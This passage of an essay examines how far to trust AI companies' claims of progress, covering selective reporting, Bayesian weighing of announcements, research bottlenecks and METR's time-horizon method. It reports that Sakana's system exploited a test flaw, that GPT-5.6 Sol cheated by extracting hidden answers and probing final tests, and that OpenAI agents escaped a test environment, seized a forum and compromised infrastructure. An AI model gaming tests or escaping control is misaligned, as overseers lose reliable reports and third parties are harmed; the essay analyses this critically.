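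Models have improved a lot since then, so those percentages are out of date, but the incentives haven't changed. As Tao observed, people whose AI makes no progress on a problem have little reason to say so, and if they do, their posts are less likely to go viral. So the public would get a skewed picture even if no company tried to create one.

Choosing among several attempts at the same problem has a similar effect. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the ten problems in the first round of First Proof, the test of unpublished research problems. Daniel Spielman, a Yale professor who helped create the test, had complained that nearly all the papers about people using language models came from the companies that make them, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

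OpenAI did better than most companies by publishing all ten of its submissions, including the failures. But its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that employees sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". It originally claimed six solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, but withdrew its answer to Problem 2 after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left at least five that it thought were probably right.

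Five out of ten was still impressive for February 2026, but someone who wants to use the model needs to know how often its first answer is correct, which is a different rate.

### Demonstrations that nobody else can repeat

On January 14, 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, described an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents spent nearly a week building a web browser from scratch. They wrote more than a million lines of code. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

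Cursor had published the code, so other people tried to run it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that an attempt to compile the code, or turn it into a program, failed with 34 errors. A search of the previous 100 saved versions found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor's post gave no build instructions and didn't identify a version that worked.

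Cursor's post never quite said that the browser worked, as embedding-shapes acknowledged, so it contained no false statement to retract. It included a video, a line about how extremely difficult browsers are to build, and an optimistic conclusion about what large groups of agents can do. As a reasonable minimum, embedding-shapes suggested a browser that compiles and displays a very simple page.

People could inspect Cursor's code, but outsiders usually can't run a company's internal models. OpenAI demonstrated a version of its o3 model in December 2024 and released a different version the following spring. ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version, said that every released setting of o3 used less computing power than that version, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The December scores may have been accurate, but they came from a system that customers couldn't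 buy.

The unit distance proof also came from an unreleased model, but mathematicians could read the proof. A claim about how often an agent finishes its work, or how much it speeds up a research team, comes with no comparable evidence to read.

### Sakana's hundredfold speed-up

Sometimes a company's claims are wrong because the company itself was fooled. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, tested them, and combined the best into new versions. CUDA kernels are small programs that tell Nvidia's chips how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Few people can write fast ones, which make AI cheaper to train and run. The company claimed that its kernels performed common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard toolkit, according to *Sakana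 AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Users on X soon found that Sakana's system didn't work. *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one of them measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the company's code. Beyer said that running the benchmark twice "with wildly different results" should have made Sakana stop and think.

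Sakana then admitted that its system had found a flaw in the testing code that let some kernels skip the check for correct answers, so they could run very fast without being right. The company apologized and promised to revise the paper. It already had reason to watch for cheating, since it had thrown out some early results after the system reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they removed the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the cheating kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. A genuine speed-up of 1.49 times is much smaller but still valuable, because it would cut running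 time by about a third.

Testing errors don't cancel out when a system is searching for high scores. If a bug makes a kernel look slow, the system discards that kernel, but one that looks 100 times faster because of a bug goes to the top of the list. The harder a system searches, the more likely it is to find a bug that inflates its scores. So a company that lets AI optimize against its own tests should be most suspicious of its best results.

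### Money and the AGI clause

Impressive claims help companies raise money, sell shares and win customers. Sakana had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, and Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to go public. Usually no one can show that money influenced a particular statement. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft created the clearest direct incentive, because for years an announcement about AI progress would have changed what each company owned and owed.

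Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' terms from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Under that definition, a system that could prove famous mathematical conjectures wouldn't have counted as AGI unless it could also generate those profits.

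These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI as early as possible and regain control of its technology, and gave Microsoft a reason to slow the process down, as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They removed most of the remaining conditions six months later. The table compares the terms that Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2026) announced.

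| | October 28, 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI declares it, an expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
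| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Mostly Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | Any cloud provider |

The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but OpenAI still had a reason to seek a verdict, because a verified declaration would have ended the payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. Under the April 2026 terms, the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say this explicitly, and it leaves the research rights unclear.

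So when OpenAI executives said in September 2026 that they were 80% of the way to AGI, they probably weren't trying to get out of paying Microsoft, but they still had customers and investors to impress.

### Reasons to understate

The counterargument is that companies would rather not reach some milestones. Crossing a threshold in a safety policy can be expensive, so a company has an incentive to find that its model falls just short.

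*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives several examples from the safety reports of 2025. OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but hadn't crossed the threshold. Yet o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests described, and OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for bioweapons, and so didn't need strong safeguards, but didn't properly explain how it decided this.

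A company can also get a low score by putting little effort into the test. Models do worse if they lack the right tools, stop early or get only one attempt. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Both changes were larger than the one in Sakana's revised paper, and they raised the results rather than lowering them.

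Companies also disclose things that embarrass them. A few days before OpenAI announced its intern, it confirmed that some of its agents had escaped a test environment, taken over an obscure German wiki forum and used it as a message board for other agents. In the intern announcement, OpenAI also mentioned that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July.

Skeptics sometimes answer that even a warning can be an advertisement, since customers who hear that a model is dangerously good at hacking also learn that it is capable. Some suspected Anthropic of this when it announced Claude Mythos without releasing it to the public. They may be right about warnings of dramatic capabilities, but customers seem unlikely to buy a product because it took over someone's forum.

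Some direct evidence on exaggeration comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It compared reported scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The reported scores were higher by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The reported score for Mistral's model, which came from an outside tester that the company endorsed, was lower than Epoch's.

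This covers one test and one model per developer, and it can't show whether a company trained its model on similar questions. But it is evidence against discounting every company number by the same amount. Anyone with access to the model can rerun GPQA Diamond, so a company that inflated its score would probably get caught. The corrected claims about Erdős problems and CUDA kernels also proved wrong as soon as outsiders could check them. Claims that no outsider can check deserve the most concern.

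### How much a claim should change your mind

A claim is good evidence if the company would be unlikely to make it when it was false. Bayes' formula turns this into a number:

P(true | claim) = P(claim | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(claim | true) × P(true) + P(claim | false) × P(false)]

Here P(true) is how likely you thought it was, before the announcement, that the company had reached the milestone, and P(claim | false) is the chance that the company would announce the milestone without having reached it. The likelihood ratio is P(claim | true) divided by P(claim | false). Multiplying your earlier odds by this ratio gives your new odds.

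Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that you give a company a 30% chance of having reached a milestone it wants to announce. It would announce success 95% of the time if it had reached the milestone and 60% of the time if it hadn't, perhaps because the definition is loose, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 have reached the milestone, and 285 of them announce it. Of the 700 that haven't, 420 claim they have. Only 285 of the 705 announcements are true, so hearing one raises your estimate from 30% to about 40%.

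Now suppose an outside auditor examines all 1,000 cases and passes 95% of the companies that have reached the milestone but only 10% of those that haven't. The auditor passes 285 companies correctly and 70 mistakenly. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, and a pass raises the probability that a company has reached the milestone from 30% to 80%. All of the improvement comes from lowering the false-pass rate from 60% to 10%, and an auditor who depends on the company for future work might not manage that.

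Companies may well resist strict outside tests. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that when Euro NCAP began publishing independent crash-test ratings in 1997, car manufacturers said the tests were so severe that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later.

The same arithmetic works for a milestone the company would rather avoid, such as a dangerous capability that would force it to delay a product. Suppose you again start with a 30% estimate that the model has the capability. If it doesn't, the company will deny having it 95% of the time. If it does, weak testing might still lead to a denial 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, the company would issue 845 denials, and the model would have the capability in 180 of those. A denial therefore lowers your estimate only from 30% to 21%.

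An admission would be much more informative, because the company would seldom make one by mistake.

| What happens | Chance if the milestone is reached | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Your estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company claims a milestone it wants | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 40% |
| Company doesn't claim a milestone it wants | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 5% |
| Outside auditor confirms a milestone | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 80% |
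| Company denies a milestone it wants to avoid | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |
| Company admits a milestone it wants to avoid | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |

The 60% in the first row should vary with the claim. For a score on a public test that anyone can rerun, 20% might be fairer, and the same announcement would then raise your estimate from 30% to 67%. For "early signs" of something with no agreed definition, the figure could be close to 95%, and the announcement would barely change your estimate. You also have to decide first what would make the claim true. For example, GPT-5 did find ten solutions if looking them up counts as finding them.

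Repeating a claim doesn't add much evidence for it. When several OpenAI employees echoed the claim about Erdős problems, they were all relying on the same literature search, so it would have been a mistake to multiply by 1.6 for each of them.

The second row implies that if OpenAI would be eager to announce reaching level 4 of its five-level scale, the lack of an announcement is stronger evidence about its progress than most of its announcements. But the company might prefer to stay quiet about a system that invents things by itself, for instance to avoid regulators' attention, and its silence would then be much weaker evidence.

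## The case that open-ended innovation is still far off

Suppose everything the companies have claimed so far is true: AI has proved famous theorems, OpenAI has its research intern, and models write most of the code at Google. Even if AI keeps improving, it could still take decades to build a system that carries out open-ended research, and longer to build one that innovates across many fields. The argument is that AI has so far automated the parts of research that are easiest to score and repeat, and that the other parts will slow everything down.

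People who make this case usually give some mix of four reasons: there is no automatic way to score the choice of a research problem, experiments take time and equipment, the work AI can't do limits how fast the whole project can go, and new ideas get harder to find. Some also doubt that language models are the right technology.

### Choosing a problem

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for proofs, which a program can check, but much less well for choosing a research direction, which may take years to produce results.

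Three people who build AI models discussed the problem in September 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One of them, Charlie O'Neill, leads model training at Baseten. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill distinguished automated research, which has a clear and measurable goal, from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance.

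O'Neill's example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind had been trying to solve intelligence through games, and then Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing. O'Neill attributed this choice to human intuition and said nobody knows whether an AI could make a similar jump. A search for better game players would not have favored this approach, because predicting text doesn't help a system win at Go.

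According to Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, a self-running research loop would have to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another goal, and keep doing this for a long time without going off course. Mistakes in judging would be especially damaging, because each judgment shapes what the system tries next.

Patel had drawn a gloomier conclusion nine months earlier. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he pointed out that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments, where AI systems learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He wrote that if the companies were really close to a system that learns the way people do, without a specially built practice environment for every skill, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed".

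The best reply is that training models on checkable tasks seems to improve their performance on other tasks too. In September, Patel's guests tried to explain why reinforcement learning had worked better than the industry had expected a year earlier. One of their explanations was that models trained on some tasks can also keep working for longer on others. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

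Nobody has shown that this extends to judgment about what to work on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported that when Epoch AI asked agents to discover a new machine-learning technique, their best attempts achieved only 15% of the gain from the technique in a recent human paper. John Schulman, the third guest and a co-founder of OpenAI, described a cycle in which a new model astonishes people, then starts to seem slow-witted after they have used it for a while. He thinks poor judgment in research and engineering could make that cycle repeat more often than people expect. Yet he also expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work on a computer within three or four years, so he evidently thinks the problem can be solved.

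### Running the experiments

A system with excellent judgment would still have to test its ideas. In AI research, this means training models, which takes computing power and often weeks or months. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but its researchers have to share the chips. If AI produces ten times as many ideas with the same number of chips, either each idea gets a tenth of the computing power or most ideas have to wait.

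In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord studies how AI progress depends on the "generation time", the time one cycle of self-improvement takes. He finds that progress can shoot up toward infinity at some fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero.

For example, suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, which add up to 12, so the system would go through infinitely many generations in a year. Now suppose each generation needs at least two months for experiments. The times become 6, 3, 2, 2, 2 and so on, and the system completes only three generations in the first year and nine by the end of the second. If each generation doubled the system's abilities, it would still be 512 times better after nine, so this kind of delay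 rules out the most explosive scenarios but not very fast progress. Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Some loops are already much shorter. O'Neill said that Cursor tests its Composer model on an internal benchmark every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved. But he said that after hundreds of tiny updates, some common training methods cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses general abilities. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but adds less new knowledge. Millidge added that if you keep training the same base model, it eventually stops improving much, so people train a new one. Cursor's five-hour updates therefore still depend on the much slower process of training new base models.

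The delays are longer outside computing. Testing whether a vaccine survives six months in a warm room, for example, generally takes six months. A system working in many fields would also need robots or willing people to do its physical work. Millidge guessed that if there is no intelligence explosion by 2036, the reason might be a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. He suggested that AI could do brilliantly on every benchmark and still never quite close the gap between simulation and the physical world.

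Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which wants to automate all work, has long made a similar point. A chapter of Patel's 2025 interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu is titled "Even reasoning models lack animal intelligence". Erdil's expectations for physical work are still fairly modest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, though folding laundry is a good deal easier than preparing cell cultures.

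Simulation can replace some of these experiments. An engineer can try a thousand wing shapes on a computer and build only the best few, and AI researchers can test an idea on a small model before paying to try it on a large one. This works best where people understand the system well enough to write down how it behaves. Nobody has a simulation of the human immune system that would let a company skip its vaccine trials, and many of the discoveries people most want from AI are in areas that are similarly hard to simulate. So the need for experiments is a strong reason to expect a long wait for independent innovation across fields, though a fairly weak reason to expect slow progress in AI research.

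### Whatever AI can't do sets the pace

Imagine that AI does 80% of the work on a project ten times faster, while people do the other 20% at the same speed as before. If the project used to take 100 days, the first part now takes 8 days instead of 80, and the second still takes 20. The total is 28 days, so the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster, not ten. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then:

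Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI has automated 80% of the work, making it another ten times faster saves little time, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before. Automating more of that 20% saves much more. This is why a company can double or triple its AI's speed at programming without its products arriving much sooner.

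Software companies have already run into this. Hale (2026) reported in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that AI was helping people write code faster and that reviewing it had become the next bottleneck. In November, OpenAI acknowledged a similar unevenness among its own researchers, whose coding agents speed up some parts of their research but not others.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they can change it. If experiments become very easy to run, a team might try 50 variations instead of spending a week deciding which to try. A company can also accept lighter review for code that can't do much damage. And the share of work that AI can't do keeps shrinking. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the example of a complex code migration that agents and developers finished six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google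 says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. By Amdahl's law, AI must have sped up at least 83% of that work, however fast it did its part.

But a migration, which moves a program from one system to another, has an unusually clear goal, because the new version should do what the old one did. People who think open-ended innovation is far off expect the difficult 20% of open-ended research to be tasks like choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer.

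### Google DeepMind's report on its own pace

Google DeepMind has published some of the most useful evidence on this because it looked at its whole research process, not just programming. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work but "humans remain involved".

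The report's numbers show how both can be true. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If the last two percentages describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of them involved both heavy AI use and repeated human input.

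The Decoder noted that AI's share of new code across Google had grown from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's internal index of its models' capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

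Amdahl's law makes this less surprising. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time. Doing it ten times faster would make the research as a whole only about 1.4 times faster. If checking the AI's code then takes half as long as writing code used to, the overall speedup falls to about 1.14 times, which would be hard to spot in a noisy index.

In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that AI was helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own.

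The two statements are mostly compatible. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean that AI helps people build the next AI. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) uses the term for a threshold beyond which AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention, and nothing Kavukcuoglu said implies that Google has crossed it. AI could also be a major factor in the lab's progress without speeding it up. If each advance takes more work than the last, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old pace.

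The faster releases are still in some tension with the October finding, which was about the speed of research from start to finish, because Kavukcuoglu credited AI with speeding up at least the last stage. The faster releases may only mean that Google got better at producing variants of one model, since the four Gemini 4 models differ mainly in how they trade speed against depth. The situation may also have changed after September, when the figures for code changes end. Google could settle this by publishing its capability index for the months since then.

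Until then, the October finding deserves more weight than the November remark, because only the finding came with figures. Both come from interested parties. A company writing a safety report has a reason to find that dangerous acceleration hasn't begun. Kavukcuoglu had good reason to sound confident, since he was speaking after what Fortune (2026) called a difficult year for the lab, with delayed models and high-profile departures.

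### New ideas get harder to find

Researchers in most fields make the easy discoveries first. Later discoveries tend to need more people, equipment and background knowledge, so a field can double its effort and still advance at the same rate. If AI research works like this, better AI has to offset the rising difficulty before it can speed up progress.

An older post on Princeton University's technology policy blog, published by CITP, uses mathematics to question I. J. Good's claim that self-improving machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to its own intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. But if designing machines is more like chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the rate might be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after time *T* would then be roughly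 *T* log *T*, which grows barely faster than a straight line. Going from 1,000 units of time to 2,000 would multiply it by only about 2.2.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam concludes from the best current data that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". His reasons include the sharply diminishing returns behind AI's impressive numbers and the exponentially growing resources that AI companies need to keep up the pace.

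To see what a number like that means, suppose one improvement to an AI speeds up research enough to bring a second improvement 15% as large, which brings a third 15% as large as the second, and so on. In this very simple loop, the improvements add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.15), or about 1.18 times the first one, so the feedback adds about 18% before it dies out. To sustain itself, the loop would need each improvement to be at least as large as the one before, which would require feedback almost seven times stronger.

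One answer is that a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as it can afford. If ideas become twice as hard to find but ten times as many researchers are looking, progress still speeds up. People may also have missed plenty of ideas. The unit distance proof combined ideas that number theorists had known for years, and a system trained on the wider literature might find many more such combinations.

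But copies of one model might all pursue the same ideas. Schulman said that reinforcement learning makes models' output less varied, so much so that they reuse the same themes and character names in stories. He also said that many open models now write like Claude because their developers trained them on its output. If models' research ideas also become less varied, a million copies could contribute far less than a million researchers.

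Naam's conclusion also doesn't imply that open-ended innovation is far off. He argues only against a sudden explosion, and expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, whose blog published Naam's essay, is agnostic about the explosion but doubts it matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects soon anyway. If Naam is right, AI companies can't count on a runaway loop to get them to open-ended innovation, but his estimate doesn't establish how long it would take without one.

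### Whether language models can get there

O'Neill raised the most basic doubt about the current approach, which combines the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, with reinforcement learning. He asked how far this is from the best learner that the same chips could run. He compared AI progress to Moore's law, the long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which looked smooth but depended on many separate breakthroughs. If AI needs a breakthrough of that kind and today's models can't find it, progress could stall just when people expected AI to take over.

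O'Neill, who trains such models for a living, said this when asked what might prevent an intelligence explosion. Others are more critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* (2026) mentions a growing number of researchers who think language models are a dead end and want new designs, though the chief scientist himself, Jakub Pachocki, expected "extremely significant improvements in the medium term".

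People could find the breakthrough themselves, as they found the transformer. Critics of language models have also been wrong about them before. Noam Brown of OpenAI says in the title quotation of *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI." By November 2026, Patel had gone from doubting the whole approach to expecting superintelligence by 2030, a view he defends in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He still thinks it's naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack some basic learning abilities. Erdil's views have changed too. The opening chapter of the 2025 interview was called "AGI will take another 3 decades", but his median for full automation is now 2040.

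These surprises are good evidence that skeptics have been bad at predicting dates. They are weaker evidence against the bottlenecks, because the biggest surprises came in mathematics, where the bottlenecks matter least. Someone who believed every argument for a long wait should still have expected mathematics to be among the first fields where AI succeeded, though perhaps not as early as 2026.

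## How a claimed level can be tested

Skeptics and enthusiasts could settle part of this argument with tests if they agreed beforehand on what a system had to do. A company can make almost any good result fit a phrase like "human-level problem-solving", but it has much less room if its claim includes these five things:

- a definition of success that the company fixed before the test
- a success rate
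- a limit on how much people may help
- a report of every attempt
- a judge who gains nothing from the answer

The claim "We now have an AI research intern" includes none of these on its own. A testable version might be "Given 50 research tasks that each took a skilled researcher two to five days, the system completes at least 30 on its first attempt, with no help after the instructions, as judged by researchers OpenAI doesn't pay." An outsider could disprove that version by running the tasks and finding that the system completed only 12.

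One good result would be enough to support the claim if the test didn't require a success rate. Without the limit on help, a researcher could rescue the system whenever it got stuck and still credit it with the result. The Riemann proof shows how hard it is to divide the credit afterwards. If OpenAI could try 200 tasks and report the best 50, a system that succeeds only 15% of the time could reach 30 successes.

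Independent testing is difficult because outsiders usually need a company's cooperation to test its newest models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR said it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers can't check whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions.

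### How METR measures a time horizon

The easiest tests to repeat are the ones a program can score, and the best-known measurement based on them is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR records how long each successful attempt takes. If several people succeed, it uses the geometric mean of their times, which gives very slow attempts less influence. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates the times for tasks that nobody attempted.
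2. The AI attempts the same tasks, and METR records how consistently it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR repeats the calculation many times on random samples of the tasks. The middle 95% of the answers give the margin of error.

You can write the curve as:

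P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *b* is 1. The AI then completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed at least 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks of an hour or less, even though its time horizon is four hours.

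METR's time-horizon estimates have wide margins of error. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. So a report that a new model beat the old record by 10% is almost uninformative, although the method can still detect severalfold changes.

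### Why GPT-5.6 Sol got three different scores

METR couldn't get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

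| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates differ so much partly because METR had few long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. When METR left out the cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. When it counted the cheating as success, Sol did so well even on the long tasks that the curve crossed 50% at a length far beyond the longest task in the test. The figure of 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of work, is therefore an extrapolation from much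 shorter tasks.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. One reason to count cheating as failure is that an employer who asks for a working program and gets a stolen answer hasn't received what they asked for. But Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours could underestimate its ability. METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

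Anyone who uses a time horizon to test a claim that AI has reached a certain stage therefore has to decide in advance how to treat cheating. They should also settle the wording of the instructions in advance, since METR thinks the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### What a time horizon leaves out

An AI with an 11-hour time horizon can replace 11 hours of human work at a 50% success rate. The most common misreading is that it can work alone for 11 hours, but it usually finishes much faster than a person would. The METR author also warns, in his list of the method's limitations, against handing over every task below the time horizon. Some tasks are only worth automating if the AI gets them right at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no mistakes in the tasks themselves. The original paper had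 about 170 tasks in total.

The results also depend heavily on the kind of work. AI's time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require viewing and using a computer screen. The author estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Some of the problems come from how METR measures the time people need for a task. Top engineers at an AI company would be faster than the professionals METR hired, which would make the tasks look shorter. METR also leaves out the time of people who gave up, because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting it would make the tasks look longer. METR had no human times for most of the longest tasks when the list was written, so it could have been misjudging the length of the tasks that matter most for the newest models.

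Companies can train their models on any task that a program can score, so models may do better on METR's automatically scored tasks than on similar office work. METR's tasks are also self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Results on such tasks don't show whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job without a manager or would need the usual feedback from one.

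METR has started to address this. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These additions cover more of what researchers do, but the test now takes more work to repeat because someone at METR had to read and judge the AI-designed evaluations.

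### Scoring a whole research project

Epoch AI tried to score an entire project by its result. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics chips (GPUs) and asked them for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

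On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower, and some of its score came from repeated runs. Epoch AI's headline figure of 15% allows for both. Fable 5's method didn't help.

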